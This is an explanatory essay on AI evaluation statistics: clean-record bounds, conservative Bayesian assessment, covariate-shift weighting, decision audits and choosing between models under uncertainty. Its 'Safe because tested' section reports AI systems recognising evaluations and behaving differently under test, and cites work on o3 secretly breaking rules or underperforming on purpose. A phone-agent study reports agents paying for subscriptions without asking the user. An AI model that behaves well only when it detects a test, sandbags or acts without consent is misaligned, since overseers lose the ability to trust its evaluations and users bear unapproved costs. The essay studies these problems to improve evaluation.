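Forecasters that are more accurate at short range are sometimes less accurate at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked AI systems to forecast quantities such as the population and treasury of empires in a strategy game. They compared each system's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the shortest range, more capable systems forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At the longest range, they forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Someone who chose a forecaster by its short-range results would therefore tend to pick one that did badly at long range.

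To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure brings them down, and gave the systems data from only the growth phase. The more capable systems detected the exponential pattern and raised their highest estimates to match, so their forecasts were much further off when the growth ended. When the growth was linear and followed by a similar drop, the more capable systems did better. The reversal also appeared in 1,339 real measles seasons from US states, where the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

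The reversal did not appear for influenza, and in COVID-19 data it disappeared when the researchers told the systems the country and starting date. It also depends on the scoring method. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level, more capable systems did better even at the longest range. A forecaster who answers "above the threshold" is penalized no more for an estimate that is a million times too high than for one that is twice too high. Merrill and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for AI forecasters use only scores of this kind.

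### Clean safety records

The record that matters most for a release decision is often a run of tests without a failure. If a system fails each trial independently with probability x, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − x)^n. With 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A reviewer who sees 300 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

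The limit holds only for trials like those in the test. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 tasks with ten near-identical versions each, the limit could be as high as 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

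Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before AI evaluators did. The usual requirement for critical computers in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software meets such a requirement.

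They considered an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Under standard assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer must see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before the program has an even chance of lasting a billion more. An observer who already strongly believes the program is reliable needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the program needs a median lifetime of a million hours and is tested for a thousand, and the observer has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

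Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit. In data from one command and control system, the total time spent on tests rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated average running time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The common faults show up early, and each later fix removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

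A developer's history has the same weakness. If an observer knows nothing at first about how often a development process succeeds, and then sees it succeed in all n attempts, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe systems, the tenth still has a 9% chance of being unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the tenth is the same kind of product, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI developers, because they intend each new system to be more capable than the previous one.

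One objection is that an AI system can now go through millions of trials in a simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had moved the limit, and said they had never claimed it was fixed. But they argued that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program misses the kind of failure that matters, another million clean trials will barely reduce that chance.

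### When the conditions of use change

IEC 61508, an industrial standard for safety-critical systems, accepts a "proven in use" record only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this is too strict, since small changes seldom make a reliable system unreliable. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor use the old evidence while allowing for the change.

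Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely have evidence for one and tend to pick a mathematically convenient shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, they make only a few statements they can defend, then report the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those statements.

For a system that has not changed, let p be the highest acceptable failure rate, ε a stricter goal that the engineers aimed for, and θ the assessor's initial confidence that they achieved it. The least favourable prior gives probability θ to a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate just above p, since a system that narrowly misses the requirement is the unacceptable one most likely to pass the tests. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is acceptable is at least

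θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

If p is 1%, ε is 0.1% and n is 300, an assessor who starts with θ at 50% ends with at least 94% confidence, but one who starts with θ at 10% is guaranteed only 63%.

When the situation changes, the assessor faces two unknown failure rates, one for the old situation and one for the new. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that more clean trials in the old situation can reduce confidence in the new one, even if the assessor is confident, with probability φ, that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. In one example, the guaranteed confidence rose until about 500 million clean trials and then fell.

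This happens because φ is an average over every value the old failure rate might have had. A very long record without failures shows that the old system was exceptionally safe, which makes it harder to match. The assessor's statement allows the remaining doubt, 1 − φ, to be concentrated on the case where the old system was nearly perfect and the new one falls just short of the requirement.

Confidence no longer falls if the assessor can make the stronger claim that, whatever the old failure rate was, the new situation has probability φ of being no more dangerous. This claim is reasonable when the only change is an extra safety monitor that can stop dangerous actions. As the number of old trials grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence approaches the value given by the formula above, with φ in place of θ and n counting only the trials since the change. Before any new trials, this limit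 equals φ. If reviewers are 90% sure that an AI system is no more dangerous after release than in the sandbox, no amount of sandbox testing can guarantee more than 90% confidence in its safety after release. A hundred trials without a failure after release would raise the guarantee to about 96%, with p and ε as before.

Stress tests can justify a high φ. If evaluators know which kinds of request cause most failures and use them more often in the test than users will, the system should fail more often in the test than in use. Salako and colleagues point out that, for each kind of request, the failure rate must be the same in both settings. The argument would not hold for an AI system that treats the same request differently outside a test.

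### Safe because incapable

An AI system can have a clean record because it could not do the harmful thing. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* with eight AI agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap could be dangerous, and used 684 in the main analysis. For example, a user asks for a song, and the app demands a subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to subscribe without asking. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also causes no harm, but without showing any judgment.

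The table gives results for five of the agents, in per cent. "Ability" is the success rate on ordinary phone tasks. The last column is the share of safe choices among cases where the agent did something relevant.

| Agent | Ability | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
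| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

A reviewer who counted only harmful actions would rank AutoGLM slightly above Gemini. AutoGLM was harmless in 90.5% of cases, but it chose the safe action in only 19.0%. Agents also looked safer when the researchers removed their screenshots. On a subset of 200 cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, because the agents failed to do anything useful in 77.0% of cases, up from 35.3%. An agent that is harmless only because it can't read the screen may stop being harmless when the next version can.

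Across the eight agents, ability correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action at the risky moment, but only at 0.239 with choosing safely once the agent acted. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. The low figure depends heavily on AutoGLM, which is weak but fairly safe in the few cases where it acts. Without it, the correlation is about 0.71. Eight agents are too few to say whether more capable ones generally choose more safely.

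The comparison of individual agents is more convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were about equally good at ordinary tasks, but Claude chose safely in 88% of the cases where it acted, and MobileAgent in only 31%. The researchers scored Claude's ordinary tasks more leniently to correct for a consistent error in where it tapped. A reviewer could not have predicted the difference in safety from the agents' capability alone. The study covered single decisions in Chinese Android apps, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

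### Safe because tested

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names, an unusually convenient chance to break a rule, or a task whose answer is easy to grade. A system can detect these features without planning to deceive. If training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, the system may have learned to be cautious in them.

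A clean test record is weak evidence that a system is well behaved if the system can recognise tests. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in one case out of ten when it does not. If it recognises every test, it will pass all 300 trials, exactly as a well-behaved system would. The likelihood ratio is 1, and more trials of the same kind would not change it. If it recognises 95% of tests, it still has a 22% chance of passing all 300, so a perfect score favours the well-behaved explanation by only 4.5 to 1. After release, the system could misbehave in up to 10% of cases, although the usual calculation from 300 clean trials gives an upper limit of 1%.

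Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tested how well AI systems recognise evaluations. They gave the systems 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from an evaluation. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the evaluation as more likely to be one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Both did better when the transcripts showed agents carrying out tasks, the setting that matters most for dangerous capabilities. Developers have since released much stronger systems, so Gemini's score probably understates how well current ones recognise evaluations.

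Another 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Schoen and colleagues, found that recognising a test sometimes changes a system's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The system often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered this reasoning so that it mentioned a test, and more common when they altered it so that it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the system recognising the tests.

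## Methods for selecting a model when the target has shifted

Evaluators who cannot score their candidate models on the target can do more than average the results they have. They can reweight those results, hold back whole kinds of task, prefer candidates that describe a cause, audit the choice, or run new tests. Each method depends on an assumption about how the target relates to the evidence.

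### Importance-weighted validation

If the target contains the same kinds of task as the test suite but in different proportions, the evaluator can correct the proportions by giving each held-out result a weight. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, define the weight of a case with inputs x as

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_evidence(x)

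which is how common such cases are in the target divided by how common they are in the evidence. The weighted error of a candidate is then

(1/n) · Σⱼ w(xⱼ) · loss(yⱼ, fⱼ(xⱼ))

where fⱼ is the candidate fitted without point j. Averaging over the evidence in effect multiplies each loss by p_evidence, which cancels the bottom of the weight and leaves an average over the target. The expected value of the weighted error is therefore exactly the target error of a candidate fitted to n − 1 points. This is true for any loss and any way of fitting.

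In the earlier example with short and long tasks, long tasks made up 5% of the suite and 70% of the target, and ordinary validation wrongly chose model A. Each short task now gets a weight of 0.30/0.95, or 0.316, and each long task a weight of 0.70/0.05, or 14. With 190 short tasks and 10 long ones, A's weighted error is

(190 × 0.316 × 0.02 + 10 × 14 × 0.30) / 200 = 0.216

and B's is 0.085. These are the two models' true errors on the target, so the evaluator correctly picks B.

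The drawback is that ten tasks now carry 70% of the weight. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which here is 200² / 1,979, or about 20. The 200 weighted results are roughly as informative as 20 results drawn from the target. Suppose the difference between the two models' losses on a single task has a standard deviation of 0.4. B's lead of 0.131 then has a standard error of about 0.09, and the evaluator would still pick A about 7% of the time.

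Sugiyama and his co-authors tested weighted cross-validation by fitting straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve, with most of the target further along the curve than most of the data. Each fit used one of 11 settings for how much to favour target-like points. The settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average target error of 0.356. Those chosen by weighted cross-validation had an average error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best settings in hindsight. The results were similar when they estimated the weights from 100 target inputs without outcomes. This matters for AI evaluation because a developer may be able to learn from usage records how long customers' tasks are, even if nobody knows how a new system would do on them.

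An evaluator can also trade accuracy for stability by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, as Sugiyama and colleagues do when fitting models. Taking square roots changes the weights in the example to 0.56 and 3.7 and raises the effective sample size to about 104. The score then applies to a mix with 26% long tasks instead of 70%. B still wins because 26% is above the break-even point of 13%, but in another example this method could change the winner.

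The method fails if the evidence contains no cases like those in the target, and the effective sample size may not reveal this. If the suite had only short tasks, each would get a weight of 0.30 and the effective sample size would be 200, which would suggest no problem. The average weight is the warning sign. It should be close to 1, and an average of 0.30 means that 70% of the target has no counterpart in the evidence.

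*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) shows how much overlap and effective sample size matter. The researchers tested a weighted method on seven engineering data sets. The method gives a 95% prediction interval, or no interval if the weighted data can't support one. When the target overlapped with the evidence and the effective sample size was above 120, the method gave an interval for at least 99% of cases, and 94–97% of the intervals contained the true value. On a data set with an effective sample size of 12, it gave no interval for 54% of cases. Using the exact weights instead of estimates did not help, so the problem was too little relevant data.

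When the target lay entirely beyond the evidence, the method gave no interval for 98% of cases on average, which is sensible. The few intervals it did give were not always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of these contained the true strength.

Weighting also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when an AI system responds differently to the same request after release.

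### Held-out groups, domains and periods

When the target includes kinds of task that the suite lacks, an evaluator can simulate this by holding out one kind of task from the suite. Machine-learning researchers call each kind a domain, such as the photographs from one camera or the patients of one hospital. In leave-one-domain-out validation, the evaluator fits each candidate to all domains but one, scores it on the held-out domain, and repeats this for every domain. The evaluator then picks the candidate with the lowest average error. The method assumes that the target differs from the known domains in roughly the way they differ from one another.

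Worst-group selection picks the candidate with the lowest error on its worst group. In the example, A's worst error is 0.30 and B's is 0.10, both on long tasks, so the evaluator picks B without knowing the target's mix. B's error cannot exceed 0.10 on any target that is a mixture of the known groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, report a satellite image classifier with an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa, a gap that an average can hide. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites work by Idrissi and colleagues in which choosing by average accuracy led to significantly worse results than choosing by worst-group accuracy.

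The evaluator has to know which group each case belongs to, and the groups have to be large enough to measure. With 20 groups of ten tasks each, the worst score may just be bad luck. Worst-group selection can also be too cautious. If the target has the suite's original mix, choosing B would increase error by 0.0185. The limit on B's error also doesn't apply to a group the evaluator has never tested.

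Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether holding out domains is better than ordinary validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each with several domains. They hid one domain as the target, trained networks on the others with 20 random settings, and compared ways of choosing among the networks. The table gives the results for networks trained in the ordinary way.

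| How the network was chosen | Average accuracy on the hidden domain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary validation on the training domains | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% |
| Validation on the hidden domain itself | 68.9% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse, although it resembles the real problem more closely. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial data set in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Without it, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The small number of domains may explain some of the rest. Several data sets have only four, so after setting aside the target and one domain for validation, the researchers had to train each network on two domains and average over three results.

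Later that year, Koh and colleagues reported the opposite for data with natural shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and photographs from new wildlife cameras. Networks chosen using data from other domains performed as well on the target as those chosen by ordinary validation, or better. These validation domains were separate from both the training data and the target, so using them did not reduce the training data. *OoD-Bench* (2021) states that this approach assumes models that generalise well to the validation set will also generalise well to the target. Neither result shows that one method is better in general, and the difference probably depends on how many domains there are and how closely they resemble the target.

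Selecting models by their performance on target data worked best in DomainBed, but it leaves no clean data for testing the selected model. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticises researchers who chose their settings on the test set of a benchmark for answering questions about images. It argues that this inflates scores even more when the test data are shifted, because the best settings for the test set are then likely to differ greatly from those for the training data.

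Lawal and colleagues also tested ordinary validation under three degrees of shift. They tuned eight methods on a random part of the evidence and compared each tuned version with its default settings. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that larger gains in validation always came with larger gains on the target.

| Target | Rank correlation of gains | Tuned version better than default |
|---|---|---|
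| Same distribution as the evidence | 0.33 | 59% |
| Overlaps with the evidence | 0.40 | 58% |
| Little or nothing like it in the evidence | 0.04 | 49% |

In the last row, choosing by validation was no better than chance, and individual choices could make the score much worse. Validation led to the same change in one method on two data sets, which made its score 419% worse on the ship engine data and 60% better on the building heating data.

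The results fit the view that overlap matters more than the size of the shift. But the 280 comparisons behind each correlation come from only seven data sets, and two of the seven hard targets had inputs that overlapped with the evidence. The study also doesn't show whether holding out part of the evidence would have led to better choices, because the researchers tuned only on random splits.

An evaluator could try this with success curves by fitting them to tasks under an hour and scoring them on tasks of one to four hours, then fitting them to tasks under four hours and scoring them on longer ones. A curve that keeps predicting the next step well is a better choice for week-long tasks than one that only predicts well on average. The evaluator still has to assume that the next step resembles the previous ones, and that assumption can be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly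 rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a curve chosen for its predictions over that range would be too optimistic about longer tasks.

Held-out periods, as in expanding-window validation, have the same weakness. For one of their data sets, Lawal and colleagues fitted models to a cheap air-quality sensor's readings from before December. One method's 95% intervals contained the true carbon monoxide level in at least 93% of the held-out hours from that period, but in only 69–74% of hours in each month from December to March. Validation on the earlier months did not reveal this drop.

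### Choosing a model by its mechanism

A candidate that describes why AI systems fail may carry over to a new target better than one that only finds patterns in the results. Suppose a system passes nearly all the database tasks in a suite because they need little planning. A black-box predictor, which uses any pattern that improves its predictions, may learn that the system passes tasks that mention databases. It will then wrongly predict success on a database task that needs a lot of planning. A candidate that relates success to the amount of planning needed can predict this result correctly, provided that planning affects the system in the same way on the new task.

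*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems. It introduces 18 scales for rating what a task demands, each with an understandable rubric that applies to any task. An evaluator measures a system's ability on each scale from its results on tasks with known demands. To predict the system's success on a new task, the evaluator rates the task's demands and enters the ratings into a statistical model fitted to earlier results. The demand ratings don't depend on which other systems or benchmarks were in the study, so they keep their meaning when systems improve.

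The study reports that this approach predicted success on individual tasks better than black-box predictors, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks, where evaluators most need help. But new benchmarks are still tests with clear answers, and the scales measure how much ability a task demands. A system may be able to carry out a harmful request and still refuse it, so a candidate model of misuse would have to include more than those demands.

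Lawal and colleagues' data on heating show how much a model's form affects its predictions outside the range of the data used to fit it. They fitted models to buildings with up to 25% glazing and predicted the heating load at 40%. The true average was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Models built from decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, because a tree gives the same prediction for all inputs beyond its last dividing point. A group of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. An engineer who knows that more glass lets out more heat could have rejected the tree models for this purpose without any data on highly glazed buildings.

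However, a causal explanation can also be wrong. Ge and colleagues' two-part model, for example, predicted a general plateau that had not appeared by November 2026. A plausible mechanism can make a wrong forecast more persuasive. The explanation may also omit a cause that was constant in the evidence but varies in the target, such as the tools available to the system.

Looking for stable relations automatically has not solved this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain. With ordinary validation, its average accuracy on hidden domains was 66.0%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. On Colored MNIST, the method did produce better networks, but ordinary validation did not reliably select them. When the researchers chose networks using the hidden domain, the method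 reached 70.2% and ordinary training reached 58.5%. With ordinary validation, both reached about 52%. Ordinary validation can favour networks that rely on unstable patterns, so the evaluator needs a selection method that fits the assumption behind the candidates.

In *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, Kato and Kawarazaki (2019) propose a partial check on whether a linear model correctly describes the relation between inputs and outcomes. They fit the model with and without importance weights. A correct model should give nearly the same parameters both times, because its true parameters are best for every mix of inputs. The model is wrong if the two fits differ by more than chance would explain, but it may still be wrong if they agree, since two mixes can happen to give the same fit. The check needs inputs from the target but not their outcomes, and it works only where the evidence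 covers the target.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to a success curve by refitting it with more weight on long tasks. If the estimated horizon changes a lot, the curve probably has the wrong shape, and the evaluator should be wary of extending it to even longer tasks.

### Audits that imitate the decision

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study a related problem in design search. A chemist or engineer has many possible designs but can test only a few. They use a statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the value of every design, then pick the one with the highest prediction. Researchers often judge surrogates by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

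A surrogate can have a high R² and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose 500 designs have a value of 1 and 500 have a value of 0, and we choose the design with the highest predicted value. If a surrogate predicts 999 designs perfectly but gives one worthless design a value of 1.1, its R² is 0.995, but we choose the worthless design. If another surrogate predicts three times the true value for every design, its R² is −7, but we always choose one of the best designs.

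Ma and Zhao prove that the design a surrogate chooses is within ε of the best in every possible set of designs if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose values differ by more than ε. The theorem also applies to choosing among models if we treat each candidate as a design and its held-out error as the prediction of its target error. The condition is then that held-out error never reverses the order of two candidates whose target errors differ by more than ε.

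The audit tests the surrogate's choices directly. In each round, the auditor draws a set of designs as large as those the surrogate will choose from in use, and the surrogate picks one. The auditor then draws one more design at random and measures the true value of both. The audit score is the fraction of rounds in which the random design is better by more than ε, so a lower score is better.

An ordinary audit, which checks predictions for randomly drawn designs, can miss whether a surrogate's errors affect which design is selected. In one task, two surrogates of the same type each overestimated about 25% of designs by more than the tolerance. When each was used to select from sets of 1,000 designs, one never led to an overestimated design and the other always did. The difference depended on whether the errors fell on the designs with the highest predictions.

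Ma and Zhao compared the audit with R² on 432 surrogates and three tasks for which they knew the true value of every design. They tested each surrogate on sets of 100 designs and measured how much value its choices lost. With 120 audit rounds, the rank correlation between the audit score and this loss was 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the task and training data. For R², it was 0.59 to 0.80 on the two tasks that involved choosing settings for standard prediction methods, and 0.33 or 0.38 on the third, which involved choosing among 15,625 neural-network designs.

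Ma and Zhao's useful result is that a fairly small audit was enough to rank the surrogates. They found even higher correlations with more rounds, but as they acknowledge, this isn't surprising, because repeating a decision many times shows how well it usually turns out. A guarantee requires many more measurements. To show with 95% confidence that a surrogate choosing from 100 designs fails at most 10% of the time, the auditor needs about 3,000 rounds, or 6,000 measurements, even if the random design never wins. Ma and Zhao also prove that no other kind of audit can do much better in the worst case. They have released the audit software but not yet the code and data for the experiments, so others can't fully check the results.

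These findings apply best to AI evaluation when an evaluator makes the same kind of choice many times and can find out the truth afterwards. For example, a risk model might select the conversation it rates most dangerous in each batch of 100 for a person to review. An auditor could have experts judge that conversation and another drawn at random, and count how often they judge the random one more dangerous. This would test how well the model chooses conversations for review, whereas its average error would mostly reflect its errors on thousands of harmless conversations.

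Choosing a forecasting curve is harder to audit. An evaluator could go back to earlier dates, choose a curve by the usual rule, and compare it with another chosen at random on the data that followed. Epoch AI's expanding windows could serve as rounds, but there are far fewer than 120, and they overlap. For catastrophic harm, no one can safely measure the true outcome even once.

A release decision may also require more than a correct ranking. A risk model could rank ten AI systems correctly but underestimate the danger of each by a factor of 100. A reviewer could use it to decide which system to examine first, but not whether any is safe enough to release.

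Ma and Zhao's audits are also valid only for the surrogate and conditions they tested, so a new audit is needed after the surrogate is retrained or the designs change. They add that an audit must never count predictions as measurements, because the surrogate could then be checked against its own mistakes. The same problem could arise in AI evaluation if a risk model's own scores were used as the labels for checking it.

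### Tests on which the candidates disagree

Instead of getting more from old results, an evaluator can choose new tests for which the leading candidates make different predictions. Suppose one candidate gives an AI system a chance p of passing a task and another gives it q. If the first is right, each independent task adds on average

D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to a pass or a failure. Starting from even odds, the evaluator needs about ln(20)/D tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1.

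The table applies this to METR's two curves for Claude Opus 4.6, assuming the curve with its own slope is right. The chances for 40-hour tasks come from extending the two curves.

| Task length | Separate slope | Fixed slope | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% | About 220 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% | Thousands |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% | About 600 |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% | About 180 |
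| 40 hours | 33% | 22% | About 90 |

Adding four-hour tasks to the suite would be almost useless for choosing between these curves. Forty-hour tasks are the most informative, but 90 new ones would be very expensive.

Fifteen-minute tasks are much cheaper than 16-hour ones, and nearly as informative if one of the two curves is exactly right. If both curves are only approximations, results on 15-minute tasks show which is closer for short tasks, but the other could still be closer for long ones. The best tests are therefore those that resemble the target as closely as possible and on which the candidates disagree.

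Testing a favoured model only where it predicts good results can miss its errors elsewhere. In one of Ma and Zhao's simulated searches, measuring the designs that the surrogate rated highest required 1,800 results before the surrogate's guarantee held, compared with 600 for measuring designs at random. The first approach rarely tested designs that the surrogate had wrongly rated low. Similarly, an evaluator who believes that a system is safe should look for requests on which a rival explanation predicts harm.

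This approach also works for candidate models that aren't curves, such as rival explanations of why a system refuses every dangerous request in a test. Evaluators can reword the requests in unfamiliar ways to distinguish a stable disposition to refuse from a habit of refusing requests in a familiar form. To check whether the system refuses only because it detects a test, they can change the signs that it is being tested and keep the request the same, much as Schoen and colleagues did when they altered o3's written reasoning. This check won't work if the system still recognises every test.

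Evaluators should not simply average the results of tests chosen this way, because they overrepresent the cases on which the candidates disagree. Importance weighting can correct for this if the evaluator gives every kind of target task some chance of being selected and records each task's probability of selection. The tests also compare only the candidates on the list. If all of them make the same wrong prediction about a task, the method gives no reason to test it.

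### Why every method needs an assumption

No method can choose reliably from the evidence alone. Suppose the suite has no tasks longer than a day, but the decision depends on week-long ones. Candidate A predicts that a system will pass 80% of the week-long tasks, and candidate B predicts 10%. The system's results on all the shorter tasks could be the same whichever prediction is right.

Any rule that uses only the evidence must choose A with the same probability, r, in both worlds. Under squared error, choosing the wrong candidate gives a regret of 0.7², or 0.49. The expected selection regret is therefore 0.49 · (1 − r) in the first world and 0.49 · r in the second. Whatever r is, at least one of these is 0.245 or more. Collecting more short tasks would not change this, because the results would be the same in both worlds.

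An evaluator can favour one world over another only by assuming something about how short tasks relate to week-long ones. An evaluator who validates on progressively longer tasks assumes that the pattern continues, and one who chooses by mechanism assumes that the same causes operate at both lengths. It may well be reasonable to ignore some imagined worlds as absurd, as with Goodman's emeralds, but a reviewer who does so is relying on knowledge beyond the test results and should be able to say what that knowledge is.

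Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable and write that "only time can tell" whether a choice was good. This seems too pessimistic for many shifts, since evidence from past shifts can count against an assumption, and even a little data from the target can replace it. In the example with short and long tasks, fewer than 30 results drawn from the target would give the evaluator a 95% chance of picking B, if the losses vary as much as before. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect and label a few cartoons. A developer can similarly release a system to a small group of users first, although those users may not include the attackers it is most worried about.

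## Deciding with several models and unequal costs of error

An evaluator who can't tell which candidate model is right about the target can keep several and choose an action in light of all of them. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, considering them all can reverse the decision that the best-scoring model supports.

Suppose two models estimate the chance that an AI system will cross a danger threshold if its developer releases it now. Model A, which has slightly lower held-out error, estimates 1%, and Model B estimates 30%. A crossing without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as delaying the release to add them. We set the loss from delay at 1 and assume for now that the safeguards remove the danger.

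If model A is right, releasing has an expected cost of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of the delay. If model B is right, releasing costs 15. A reviewer who gives B a weight of w and A the rest gets an expected cost of

50 × (0.01 + 0.29w) = 0.5 + 14.5w

With a weight of 10% on B, releasing has an expected cost of 1.95 and the decision reverses. The reversal happens when the weight on B reaches 0.5/14.5, or about 3.4%. A reviewer who uses only model A because its error is lower in effect gives B a weight of zero. To justify the release, the reviewer needs to believe that A is at least 28 times as likely to be right as B, and a slightly lower held-out error is not nearly enough evidence for that.

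The switching point depends heavily on the costs.

| Cost of a crossing, in delays | Chance of a crossing at which delay is better | Weight on B at which delay is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 66% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 2% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1% | Any weight above zero |

Reviewers who disagree about B may therefore still agree on what to do. If a crossing is five times as bad as a delay, a reviewer who gives B a weight of 10% and one who gives it 50% would both release. If it is 50 times as bad, both would wait.

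### Which candidates to keep

Before assigning weights, an evaluator can discard the candidates that the data clearly show to be worse. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) give a procedure for this in *The Model Confidence Set*. The evaluator first tests whether all the candidates have the same expected loss. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the evaluator removes a candidate that performed poorly and tests the rest again. The procedure stops when the test no longer rejects equal expected loss, and the remaining candidates form the model confidence set.

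If every test uses a 10% significance level, the final set contains the best candidate with a probability of at least 90% in large samples. Errors do not accumulate here as they usually do in repeated testing, because with enough data the procedure almost never removes the best candidate while worse ones remain. The main risk is a wrong rejection once only equally good candidates are left, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

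The size of the set depends on how informative the data are. When Hansen and his co-authors applied the procedure to forecasts of US inflation, only a few models survived in a volatile period. In a later, calmer period, the data contained much less information about which models were best. Steady growth in AI capability causes the same difficulty, because most reasonable curves predict it well. Epoch AI's set of best-performing growth curves follows a similar idea, but without the formal guarantee.

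The guarantee assumes that the expected difference in loss between any two candidates stays the same over time, which a structural break would violate. It also applies to the best candidate under the evidence conditions, so the procedure could eliminate the one that is best on the target. Hansen and colleagues note that it gives no information about models left off the list.

If all the surviving models lead to the same action, the reviewer can take it without weighting them. In the release example they lead to different actions, so the weights matter.

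### Bayesian averaging and stacking

Bayesian model averaging uses Bayes' rule to weight each candidate by its probability of being the true model. The combined prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. This is the best possible combination if the true model is on the list and the prior probabilities are correct, but both conditions are hard to meet.

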